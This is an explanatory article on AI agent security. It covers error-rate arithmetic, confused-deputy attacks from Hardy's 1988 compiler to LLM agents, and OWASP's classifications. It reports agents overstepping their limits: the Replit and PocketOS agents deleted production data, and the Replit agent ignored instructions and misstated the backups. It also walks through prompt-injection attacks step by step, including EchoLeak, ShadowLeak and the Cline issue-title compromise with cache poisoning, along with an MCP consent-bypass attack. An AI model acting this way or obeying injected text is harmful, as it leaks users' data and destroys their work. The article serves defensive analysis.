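The real rate per call is probably far lower than the benchmarks' figures, but agents make so many calls that it can still add up to a serious risk.

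The chance p that one call does lasting damage can be split along the same four steps that the incidents followed:

p = e × a × (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Here e is the chance that the call is wrong, a is the share of wrong calls that could do serious damage under the agent's grant, g is the share of those dangerous calls that a gate stops, and r is the share of the rest that somebody can undo. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 1,000 is wrong, one wrong call in ten is dangerous, there is no gate, and nobody can undo the damage. Then p is 1 in 10,000.

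If calls go wrong independently of each other, the chance of at least one damaging call among n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of at least one damaging call in 10,000 is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The average is one damaging call per 10,000, but the chance is below 100% because some runs of 10,000 contain two or more and others contain none. An agent that makes 200 calls a day reaches 10,000 in 50 days, and a company with a hundred such agents reaches it in half a day.

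| Number of calls | No gate (p = 1 in 10,000) | Gate that stops 90% (p = 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

A gate that stops nine damaging calls in ten is worth having, but if the company then uses its agents ten times as much, as many damaging calls will get through as before. A better model has the same limitation, since it lowers e without bringing it to zero. If the credential permits nothing dangerous, a is zero, and there are no damaging calls however much the agent is used. This is the strongest argument for removing permissions that an agent doesn't need, even if it has never misused them.

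Real errors are correlated. An agent that has confused production with staging will probably keep confusing them for the rest of the session. Suppose the 10,000 calls come in 1,000 sessions of ten, and each session has a 1 in 10,000 chance that all its calls do damage; otherwise none do. The chance of any damage drops to 9.5%, but each bad session now contains ten damaging calls, so the average number stays at one. Clustering therefore makes disasters rarer but larger, which is worse if the company can't survive the larger ones.

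A count of calls also doesn't measure how much each call can destroy. At PocketOS, one call was enough. The headline of TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes an alleged case in which Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A limit of ten delete commands a minute would have saved nearly all of them if the agent deleted them one at a time, but not if one command deleted a whole folder.

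A record of 10,000 calls without an accident is limited evidence that an agent is safe. If the true accident rate were 3 in 10,000, the agent would still have about a 5% chance of making 10,000 independent calls without an accident, so at the usual 95% confidence level, this record rules out only higher rates. At that rate, the chance of at least one accident in the next 10,000 calls is 95%. The record also provides no evidence about situations the agent hasn't met yet, such as its first credential mismatch in staging.

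## Confused-deputy attacks, from the 1988 compiler to LLM agents

The database losses at Replit and PocketOS were unintended, but people can also deliberately turn a program's permissions against its owner. One way of doing so, the confused-deputy attack, takes its name from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells how a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, destroyed a company's billing records. Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years before the paper at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

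### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept the compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it on their own programs and name a file to receive debugging information. Tymshare wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so the compiler recorded statistics in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. The compiler had to update STAT no matter who was running it, so it needed its own permission to write there. The operating system provided this through a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

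The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user found out the name, and this happened:

1. The user ran the compiler and named BILL as the file for debugging information.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a licence for SYSX and allowed the request.
4. The compiler wrote the debugging information over the billing records.

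Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant harm. He writes only that "some user came to know" the name, though he later calls the overwriting a crime. The loss would have been the same whether the user hoped to escape a bill or was just curious.

Hardy explains why the obvious checks on the file name fail. The compiler couldn't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access might want output there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that part of the code. Banning only BILL would have left the other sensitive files exposed.

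The code that wrote debugging information was correct at first. It became unsafe, without any change to the code, when Tymshare gave the compiler the licence. The same can happen to an agent when a developer connects a new tool. An agent that reads web pages may be fairly harmless until someone gives it access to a mailbox, after which an attacker could use any page it reads to get at the mail.

### Ambient authority

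The compiler had the permissions of the user who ran it, which let it write to that user's files, and a licence that let it write in SYSX. The programmers meant the compiler to use the licence for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging information. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name. The compiler could not specify which permission to use, so the operating system allowed the request if any of the compiler's permissions was sufficient.

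Security researchers now call this ambient authority, a term Hardy doesn't use. A program's permissions apply to whatever the program does, without the request specifying which permission it relies on. This is convenient because a programmer can write "open this file" and let the operating system work out which permission applies. But it also hid the fact that the user had no right to write to BILL, and checking for that right would have saved the billing records.

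Tymshare first tried to fix this by adding a system call that let the compiler "switch hats". The compiler could then ask to open BILL using only the user's permissions, and the operating system would refuse. Hardy reports that this soon proved inadequate, because some applications needed more than two sets of permissions and some permissions had nothing to do with files. The last time he wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

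Least privilege would have protected BILL but not STAT. The compiler only needed to write to STAT, but its licence covered the whole directory, which OWASP would now call excessive permissions. Even if the licence had covered only STAT, a user could still have named STAT as the output file and ruined the statistics. The compiler couldn't do its job without permission to write to STAT, so no reduction in its permissions could have prevented this. Hardy reminds readers who want to solve the problem another way that STAT needs protection too.

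### How capabilities solve it

Hardy's solution is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler would have a capability for STAT from the start and would use it to record statistics. Users who wanted debugging information would pass the compiler a capability for their chosen file instead of typing its name.

A user without access to BILL or STAT has no capability for either file and so can't pass one to the compiler. The compiler doesn't need to inspect file names, and the operating system doesn't need to determine which of the compiler's permissions applies, because each request includes the capability that authorizes it.

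Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. He reports that capability systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. He worked for Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so his assessment isn't neutral, but the logic of the solution doesn't depend on his claims about size and performance. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined drawbacks than they gained.

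### The same mistake in a web browser

Cross-site request forgery is the confused-deputy attack most web developers know. When a customer logs in to a bank's website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests so that the bank can recognise the customer. If the customer then opens a malicious page in another tab, a hidden form on that page can make the browser send the bank a request to transfer money to the attacker. The browser attaches the cookie as usual, and a bank with no further protection makes the transfer.

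The attacker never learns the customer's password or sees the cookie. The cookie is ambient authority because it shows whose browser sent the request but not whether the customer or the attacker's page caused it. Websites can prevent the attack by putting an unpredictable value that the attacker's page can't read in their own forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. Browsers can also leave the cookie out of requests that another site starts. Neither measure requires anyone to judge whether a request looks suspicious.

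### The parts of the attack in an LLM agent

An attack of this kind needs a deputy with some authority, an attacker who lacks that authority, and a channel through which the attacker can influence the deputy. All of them have counterparts in an LLM agent:

| Case | Deputy | Authority | Person without it | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tymshare | Compiler | Licence to write in SYSX | User of the compiler | Name of the output file |
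| Cross-site request forgery | Browser | Customer's login cookie | Owner of the malicious page | Hidden form |
| Payroll agent | Agent | Agent's own database account | Employee who may not see salaries | Question to the agent |
| Mail assistant | Assistant | Employee's access to the mailbox | Stranger who sends an email | Text of the email |

An attacker can attempt much more against an LLM agent than against the compiler, where a file name could only redirect one write. The attacker can write text instructing the agent to use any of its tools in any order, and can phrase those instructions in endless ways.

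The last two rows describe different attacks. The payroll agent can do things its user can't, and the user exploits this. The mail assistant has exactly its user's permissions, and the attacker is someone other than the user. Both kinds of attack are older than LLMs, since Tymshare's compiler resembles the payroll agent and the browser resembles the mail assistant.

### When the user is the attacker

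*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines confused-deputy attacks as the payroll kind only. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a subject (a person or program) and a resource. The attack occurs when a user who has logged in properly gets the agent to access a resource, and

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

where ∉ means "is not in" and ∈ means "is in". In the framework's example, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the employee sees the salaries.

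The employee in this example asks a plain question and the model understands it correctly, so no trickery is needed. The employee might not even know that salaries are off limits, just as Tymshare's user may have had no bad intentions. The fault and the remedy are the same as with the document store's shared account, so the query should run under the employee's identity.

OWASP's guide to agent threats also limits the term "confused deputy" to agents with "higher privileges than the user". Its example is an agent that runs database queries without properly checking the user's input and credentials, so an attacker can make it run queries they couldn't run themselves. OWASP recommends least privilege and verifying that whoever submits a prompt has permission for the requested action.

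The user in such an attack can also be another agent. *OWASP ASI03*, the security company PointGuard AI's summary of one entry in OWASP's list for agents, applies the term to cases in which an agent with few permissions passes valid-looking instructions to one with many. If the second agent trusts the first and doesn't check on whose behalf the first is acting, a person with access only to the weaker agent can use the stronger one's permissions.

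### When the attacker is someone else

OWASP's check doesn't protect the mail assistant. An employee who asks for a summary of their inbox has permission to read every message in it and to send mail. If a stranger's email makes the assistant forward those messages, the mail server checks the employee's permissions and allows it. In the framework's notation, (user, resource) ∈ R, so its definition doesn't cover the attack.

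The definition would cover both kinds if it compared the agent with whoever caused the action instead of with the user. The assistant has a right to the employee's mail that the stranger lacks. David C uses the term roughly this way in the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He describes a privileged component that is coerced into making a request for "a less-privileged attacker", who may or may not be the user.

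OWASP does cover attacks by third parties, but under other names. Its guide classifies an agent acting on malicious data as Tool Misuse, which happens "within authorized permissions", and also as manipulation of the agent's goals. Under identity spoofing, it lists a similar attack in which planted text makes an agent send malicious emails in a legitimate user's name. Running every tool under the user's identity solves the problem for the payroll agent but not for the mail assistant, and a developer who looks up only "confused deputy" in the guide could easily conclude that it works for both.

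### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the company Aim Security discovered it by combining four ordinary features. An outsider could email an employee, Copilot had access to the organisation's content, the model followed instructions in text it retrieved, and Copilot's output could trigger a request to an outside server. In a controlled test, the email made Copilot retrieve data from outside the email and encode it in a request the attacker could observe.

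The attacker needed no account at the company, and the employee didn't have to click anything. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack of that name, calls it the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production LLM system. The attack was real-world in that Copilot was in commercial use and the attack chain worked, but there is no known victim. Sotiropoulos and colleagues' announcement of OWASP's list for agents gives EchoLeak as an example of Agent Goal Hijack, a separate category from Identity and Privilege Abuse. That classification fits the guide's narrow use of "confused deputy", since the attack didn't require Copilot to have more access than its user.

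Unlike EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in Copilot required the victim to click a link, which gave them a last chance to notice the attack. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link. The attacker received the information only if the user clicked. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

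ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, made the attack harder for the victim's employer to detect. An email with instructions hidden from view could make the agent search a connected Gmail account for sensitive data and send it out by visiting the attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and devices might have recorded nothing. *Compositional Threat Analysis* dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to early August, and treats the case as a demonstration, with no evidence of a campaign against real users.

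The third party can also be inside the organisation. The references in OWASP's Excessive Agency entry include a report by the security company PromptArmor on the theft of data from private channels through Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace chat service. A private channel is closed to some colleagues as well as to strangers, so a colleague without access could have a motive to attack it.

### The Cline compromise of February 2026

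EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers, but the compromise of Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installations, ended with a package being installed on real users' computers. *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, gives the fullest account.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to their GitHub repository to read each new issue and post a first response. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, and anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. Although its job was only to read and reply, its tools included file editing and a shell.

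The application inserted each issue's title directly into the model's prompt. Khan found that an attacker could write a title that made the model install a software package of the attacker's choosing, whose code would run before the model could inspect it. He tested this on a copy of Cline's repository, and the model installed the package every time.

The agent had no direct access to Cline's publishing credentials. But GitHub lets a project's automated jobs share a cache of reusable files, and the agent's job shared one with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker who could run code in the agent's job could plant files in the cache, wait for the publishing job to load them, and steal its credentials. The attacker could then use those credentials to publish the normal version of Cline as well as the nightly one.

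Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach the company several more times without getting a substantive answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline also said it had replaced its credentials, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, a service that distributes software packages. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

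The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who considered the overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. A thief who wanted to do harm could have installed malware instead.

Published accounts disagree about how the thief got the token. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that someone exploited "the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be right if Cline removed the agent on 9 February, as it told Khan, so the theft must have happened earlier or by another route. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says the attacker found Khan's test code before he published his findings and used it against the agent. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly publishing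 jobs between 31 January and 3 February, but he calls the agent only the most obvious way in and says the February publisher was "presumably" someone who had exploited the same flaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. The flaw and the unauthorised release are well documented, but the link between them is likely rather than proven.

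The attack on Cline's agent fits both kinds. A stranger who opened an issue was in effect the agent's user, and had far fewer rights on Cline's systems than the agent did. For the maintainers, the agent was working on their behalf, and the issue title was untrusted content from a third party. The two kinds are hard to tell apart whenever an agent takes its tasks from the public. Either way, the agent was a confused deputy only for the first step. It never had authority to publish Cline, and the rest of the attack relied on a shared cache and on credentials that covered both versions of the product.

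### A confused deputy in the Model Context Protocol

Developers of MCP servers may also see the term "confused deputy" used for a login problem that doesn't involve a model. It arises with proxy servers that connect many applications to one outside service. Suppose a proxy connects AI applications to an online file store. The proxy uses a single fixed client ID with the file store's login system for every application.

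According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the attack is possible if four conditions hold:

- the proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service;
- new applications can register with the proxy automatically;
- the outside service's login system stores a cookie after the user first gives consent;
- the proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each application separately.

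The attack then works like this:

1. The user connects an honest application through the proxy and consents. The login system stores a cookie recording consent for the proxy's client ID.
2. The attacker registers an application with the proxy and gives the attacker's own server as the address for replies.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a login for this application, and the user clicks it.
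4. The browser sends the cookie. The login system recognises the proxy's client ID and skips the consent page.
5. The attacker's server receives an authorisation code, exchanges it for an access token and can now use the file store as the user.

The user agreed to let one application use the proxy, but the cookie records only that they approved the proxy. As in cross-site request forgery, the browser supplies proof of the user's authority for a request the attacker prepared.

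The guidance requires proxies to keep a list of the applications each user has approved and to check it before sending the user to the outside login. For a new application, the proxy must show a consent page with the application's name, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must also reject that address if it doesn't exactly match the registered one. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates automatic registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

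MCP also forbids a related practice, token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token that was not issued for it and forwards it unchanged. The downstream service may then trust the request as though the MCP server had checked it. Its logs may also attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes incidents harder to investigate.

Both problems come from mistakes in how servers exchange tokens and record consent, so a better language model would not help, but developers can fix the mistakes in ordinary code and test the result.

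### Is an LLM inherently confusable?

David C argues that this kind of complete repair isn't available for language models. He suggests that developers think of prompt injection less as code injection and more as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A classical confused deputy can be fixed, for example with a capability or a separate consent for each application, but an LLM can't because it doesn't distinguish instructions from data. He presents this as his own argument, not an established result, and elsewhere in the post he says only that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated".

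The comparison with Hardy's compiler supports him and suggests that the LLM's problem is worse. Different parts of the compiler's code wrote the statistics and the debugging information, so the programmers always knew which permission each part should use. They lacked only a way to tell the operating system, and capabilities gave them one. In an LLM agent, the employee's request and the stranger's email reach the model as one input, so even the model can't reliably identify which of them a call serves.

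Capabilities can still limit the damage if ordinary code hands them out before the model reads anything untrusted. If an employee asks for a summary of two messages, the application could give the model references to only those two, and the model couldn't open a third whatever the messages said. But if the employee asks the assistant to go through the inbox and answer whatever needs answering, the model must be able to read every message and send mail. A stranger's email could then lead it to use valid capabilities on the stranger's behalf. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for agents that pass work to each other, therefore ties each capability to a holder, a purpose and a set of permitted destinations as well as to a resource.

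"Inherently" also describes the model more accurately than the application. A model with no tools and no private data has no authority to misuse. Tymshare's compiler was also harmless until it received the licence. In line with this, David C recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, and advises against using LLMs where the remaining risk would be intolerable. People are also confusable deputies, since phishing can trick them, and companies respond by limiting what one employee can do alone.

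Prompt injection is still worth distinguishing from the confused-deputy problem. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the latter by a mismatch of permissions, whether or not the model has been manipulated. Each problem can also occur without the other. Hidden text on a web page can make a summariser with no tools give a false summary, which is prompt injection without any misuse of authority. The payroll agent and the MCP proxy can both serve the wrong person without anyone injecting a prompt.

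David C's description therefore fits EchoLeak and the mail assistant well, where an attacker uses prompt injection to act with someone else's authority. It does not fit every case. A company that treated the payroll agent as a prompt-injection problem might buy a filter, but the filter would not stop the employee's question about salaries, because the question contains no malicious instructions.

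## How excessive agency and confused deputies differ and overlap

The payroll agent from the previous section is a confused deputy that also has excessive permissions in OWASP's sense, and running each query under the employee's own identity fixes both problems. Either problem can also occur without the other. An agent can have far more power than it needs without anyone exploiting it, or have only the power it needs and still use it for the wrong person.

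| | Excessive Agency | Confused deputy |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The grant is larger than the job requires | The agent uses its authority for someone who lacks it |
| Does it need an adversary? | No, although an adversary can exploit it | It needs someone without the authority to cause the action, usually but not always in bad faith |
| What selects the harmful action | A model's mistake or an attacker | The request or text of the person without authority |
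| What evidence reveals it | A comparison of the grant with the job | A trace from the action back to whoever caused it |
| Who can fix it | Whoever set the grant | Whoever decides how the application ties authority to requests |

A reviewer can measure excessive agency before an agent runs by comparing the agent's tools, scopes and unchecked actions with its job. A confused deputy is harder to find this way. The mail server's log looks the same whether the employee or a stranger's email prompted a message, so an investigator needs a record that links the tool call to the text that prompted it. OWASP's guide to agent threats treats the lack of such records as a separate threat and notes that agents' parallel reasoning and execution make tracing difficult.

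PointGuard AI describes a related "attribution gap" that arises when an agent has no identity of its own. If the agent had one, the log could record that the agent sent the message rather than the employee, but it still wouldn't record whose words led the agent to send it.

The repair also falls to different people. A developer can delete an unneeded function in minutes, unless the service offers only coarse scopes. If a mail assistant follows strangers' instructions, the repair falls to the application's developer, who controls what the model reads and what happens to its tool calls. The mail server can't detect where an instruction came from, the model's maker can only make the model more resistant to such instructions, and the employee may never see the malicious text.

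### Why ordinary error rates do not predict attacks

Suppose a company tests a mail assistant on 100,000 ordinary messages, and the assistant sends private information to the wrong person once. That error rate is a rough guide to future accidents if future mail resembles the test mail. It is almost no help in predicting attacks, because an attacker doesn't pick messages at random from ordinary mail.

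Let L(x) be the expected loss when the agent reads input x. A test on ordinary use estimates the average of L(x) over the inputs that normally arrive. An attacker looks for

max L(x), over all x in A

where A is the set of inputs the attacker can supply. A sentence that no honest correspondent would write contributes nothing to the average but could produce the maximum.

The attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success, by the formula used earlier for accumulating errors. Real attempts aren't independent, since repeating a wording that the model reliably ignores is useless, but the attacker can change the wording after each failure. Repeated attempts may alert the company. An attacker can reduce this risk by practising on a private copy, as the researcher who found Cline's flaw did with a copy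 of its repository.

Attacks also change the other terms in the accident formula given earlier, p = e × a × (1 − g) × (1 − r). An attacker asks for a dangerous call, so a, the share of wrong calls that could do serious damage, is close to 1 if the grant permits any. If 2% of attempts work and there is no gate and no way to undo the damage, p is 1 in 50 per attempt, which is 200 times the 1 in 10,000 of the earlier example. The attacker can also choose actions that nobody can undo and word them so that an approver is likely to accept them. Least privilege helps with both accidents and attacks because a is zero if the grant permits nothing dangerous.

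Resistance to attack doesn't show that an agent makes few mistakes, either. Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the planted instructions in the tests described earlier, yet Claude Code did poorly on Ji and colleagues' tasks, which involved no attacker. The two evaluations used different tasks and scoring, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But a developer who had only one of them would miss a large part of the risk.

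### Four combinations

The table below groups cases by whether the grant is excessive and whether an attacker is present. It counts a grant as excessive if it has any of OWASP's three root causes.

| | No attacker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Excess grant** | PocketOS: an agent working in staging used a token created for managing web domains to delete the production data | Cline: an agent that only had to read and answer issues also had a shell, so an issue's title could make it install a stranger's software |
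| **No excess grant** | A document assistant lists 40 old drafts, and the employee approves their deletion without noticing a signed contract among them | An assistant whose job is to read and answer mail reveals confidential information to a stranger |

Granting fewer permissions would have helped in the top row but would do little in the bottom row. A prompt-injection filter could help only in the right-hand column.

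The document assistant needs its delete function, can access only the employee's folder and waits for approval. It still deletes a contract because the model and the employee make the same mistake. Giving an assistant only the functions, permissions and autonomy it needs therefore limits accidents but does not rule them out.

### A confused deputy with no excess permission

OWASP's mailbox attack relies on a send function that a summariser doesn't need. Suppose instead that a company uses an assistant to answer sales enquiries. A stranger posing as a customer writes, "Before we order, could you tell us what discount your other customers received this month?" The assistant searches the mailbox, as it must to answer ordinary questions, and replies to the sender. The assistant is a confused deputy because it has used its own access to give the stranger information that the stranger has no right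 to see.

A read-only tool or a read-only scope would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer do its job. Letting it write only to people who wrote first wouldn't help, because the attacker wrote first. Limits on each tool may not help either. OWASP warns in its guide that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways even when each tool enforces its own restrictions, for example by retrieving sensitive data with one tool and putting it in a response that a user can see.

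OWASP might still call the assistant's autonomy excessive if it sends replies unchecked, depending on whether one sales reply counts as a high-impact action. Suppose the company therefore has an employee approve every reply. The employee sees a polite answer to a customer's question and presses "send". The assistant now has no excess functions or permissions and doesn't act alone, but the stranger still gets the information. One of the main attractions of OWASP's definition is that a reviewer can tell in advance whether an application has Excessive Agency. That would no longer be possible if an approver who misses a leak counted as not having verified anything, because every successful attack would then prove that the check was inadequate.

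Someone who defines the job more narrowly is harder to answer. They could argue that the assistant needed only the sender's own correspondence to deal with this email, so its access to everyone else's was excessive. Wu and colleagues judge excess for each request in much this way. Restricting the search to the sender's correspondence would stop this leak, but it would also prevent the assistant from telling an honest customer whether other buyers had solved a technical problem. Somebody or something would also have to decide which messages an email justifies opening, and the attacker may have written that email.

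Developers grant permissions for a whole application or, at best, for a task, and at that level an agent can be a confused deputy without any excess permission. If a grant instead contained exactly the right actions for each message, every harmful action would be excessive by definition, and the two problems would be the same. But nobody could write such a grant without already knowing which requests the agent should serve.

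### When one account causes both problems

A shared, highly privileged account is an excessive permission and also makes a confused-deputy attack by the user possible. Let A be everything the account can reach and U everything the user may see. The set

A \ U

contains what the account can reach and the user can't. An agent rarely needs any of it to serve that user, so it is normally excess. It is also everything the user could gain by employing the agent as a deputy. In the earlier document-store example, it contains 99,500 documents. If the agent runs under the user's identity, the set is empty and this attack is impossible.

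In some jobs, the agent does need part of A \ U. Suppose a personnel agent tells employees the average salary in their department. It has to use individual salaries that the employee may not see, so running it under the employee's identity would break it. Hardy's compiler was in the same position with its statistics file. The developer of the personnel agent could give the model a function that returns only the average. A few lines of ordinary code would then have access to the salaries, but the model would not. (In a department of two, the average would still reveal the colleague's salary.)

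Excessive agency and confused deputies therefore overlap heavily when the attacker is the user, but much less when the attacker is a third party, because a stranger can exploit even a mail assistant that has exactly its user's permissions.

### Is Excessive Agency the category for accidents?

OWASP's definition of "Excessive Agency" covers attacks as well as accidents, so the term can't be kept for accidents and "confused deputy" for attacks. The entry lists both hallucination and prompt injection as triggers, and its only scenario, the mailbox one, is an attack. One of the entry's five references is a post called "Confused Deputy Problem" from the security blog Embrace the Red.

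Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app developers, also focuses more on attackers. It explains that an attacker can use prompt injection to exploit the agency granted to a model for malicious purposes, although its definition also covers "unintended" actions. The attacks on Cline's agent therefore count as Excessive Agency just as much as the deletion at PocketOS. The division is right only in that the root causes are in the application's design, so an application can have the vulnerability even when there is no attacker.

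OWASP's guide to agent threats focuses mainly on attackers. It describes threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective". It defines Tool Misuse as attackers manipulating an agent into abusing its tools, and Privilege Compromise as attackers exploiting weak permission management. Neither category covers a model that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder.

The closest match in the guide is Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours, which, according to the summary table, arises "without direct malicious input". But the longer description includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. OWASP also distinguishes this threat from hallucination because it attributes the behaviour to advanced reasoning and not just random error. An investigator would often struggle to tell the two apart, because a tool call looks the same in either case.

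### The same ground in the Agentic Top 10

OWASP (2025) says more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies gave input on its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but wanted to cover agent security in more depth. None of the ten entries is called Excessive Agency. The descriptions and examples below come from their announcement, but the last column is an interpretation, not OWASP's mapping.

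| Entry | What goes wrong | OWASP's example | Relation to Excessive Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden prompts make an assistant leak data | EchoLeak | Trigger |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses legitimate tools destructively | Amazon Q, a coding assistant | Excessive functionality or autonomy |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials take an agent far beyond its intended scope | None given | Excessive permissions |
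| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Attackers poison components that agents load while running | GitHub MCP exploit | Trigger |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language leads an agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent | Open-ended tools |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted memories change later behaviour | Attack on Google's Gemini | Trigger with a delay |
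| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None given | Trigger |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | False signals spread through automated pipelines | None given | Excessive autonomy |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None given | Failure of the approval gate |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent shows misalignment, concealment or self-directed action | Replit | Trigger, without an attacker |

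The Excessive Agency entry separates triggers from root causes. The agentic list has entries for both, so one incident can easily fit two entries, one for its trigger and one for the fault that allowed the damage.

Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) is the entry closest to Excessive Agency as a whole. TechRepublic's summary lists its causes as "ambiguous prompts, over-privilege, or poisoned inputs". Ambiguous prompts can cause misuse without an attacker, so this entry is broader than Tool Misuse in OWASP's guide, despite the similar name. The security company Fidelis Security gives the example of an agent that deletes records instead of only reading them. If the agent's job was only to read records, its delete function was also excessive functionality in the older sense.

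PointGuard AI instead calls Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) the agentic evolution of Excessive Agency. Both links are reasonable, since ASI02 takes over most of the older entry's concern with functions and ASI03 most of its concern with permissions. The patterns that PointGuard AI lists under ASI03 include:

- a manager agent that gives a specialised worker all its own access;
- an agent that keeps credentials in memory, where a later session misuses them;
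- a workflow whose authorisation is valid at the start but no longer fits by the end;
- a weak agent that passes valid-looking instructions to a stronger one.

The manager agent grants the worker excessive permissions, whether or not the worker misuses them. When the weak agent exploits a stronger one, the stronger agent is a confused deputy, and Aikido, another security company, also puts such cases under ASI03. The case of a stranger manipulating a mail assistant fits better under Agent Goal Hijack, so a developer who wants everything on confused deputies has to read at least two entries.

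### Disputed classifications

OWASP classifies EchoLeak as Agent Goal Hijack, which emphasises how the attack began. In OWASP's LLM list, the same case could fall under Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure or, because Copilot's output could trigger a request to an outside server, Improper Output Handling. Whether it also involved Excessive Agency depends on whether Copilot needed the ability to trigger such requests. A developer who relied only on the Agent Goal Hijack label might concentrate on hidden prompts and fail to block the requests that could carry data out of the company.

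Filing the Replit incident under Rogue Agents is more doubtful. The agent did ignore repeated instructions, but its false statement about the backups has a simpler explanation than deliberate concealment, as discussed earlier. Whether the agent was "rogue" in any useful sense is unclear from the public evidence, but its ability to delete live data it had no need to touch is well established. Under ASI02 or ASI03, developers would more easily find the measure that would have prevented the loss, which was a separate database.

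The word "rogue" also has two meanings. Indusface, a security company, describes ASI10 as misalignment that develops without any attacker. OWASP's guide uses the heading Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems for "malicious or compromised" agents, including agents that spread a backdoor to others. Readers might expect the terms to agree, because OWASP updated the guide to match the Top 10 when it released the list. OWASP's press release also uses a different name for ASI01, Agent Behavior Hijacking.

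### For and against overlapping categories

The best argument for letting categories overlap is that one incident can have several causes, which different people can fix. In the mailbox scenario, the team that handles incoming text can work on prompt injection while the team that manages credentials narrows their scope. If OWASP forced every case into one category, one of these teams might conclude that it had nothing to do. Overlap also helps organisations that already use another framework. OWASP announced in September that the 2026 LLM list has expanded mappings to the agentic list and to outside catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, a collection of techniques for attacking AI systems.

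Overlap causes more trouble when people count incidents. Suppose that of 100 incidents in a database, 40 involve both prompt injection and excessive agency, 20 involve only prompt injection, 10 involve only excessive agency, and 30 involve neither.

| Counting rule | Prompt injection | Excessive agency | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label that fits | 60 | 50 | 30 | 140 |
| One label, shared cases go to prompt injection | 60 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
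| One label, shared cases go to excessive agency | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 |

Counting an incident once for each of its labels turns 100 incidents into 140. Allowing only one label per incident avoids this, but the order of the two risks then depends on the rule for labeling incidents that fit both. This matters for OWASP's 2026 ranking, a quarter of which came from incident data.

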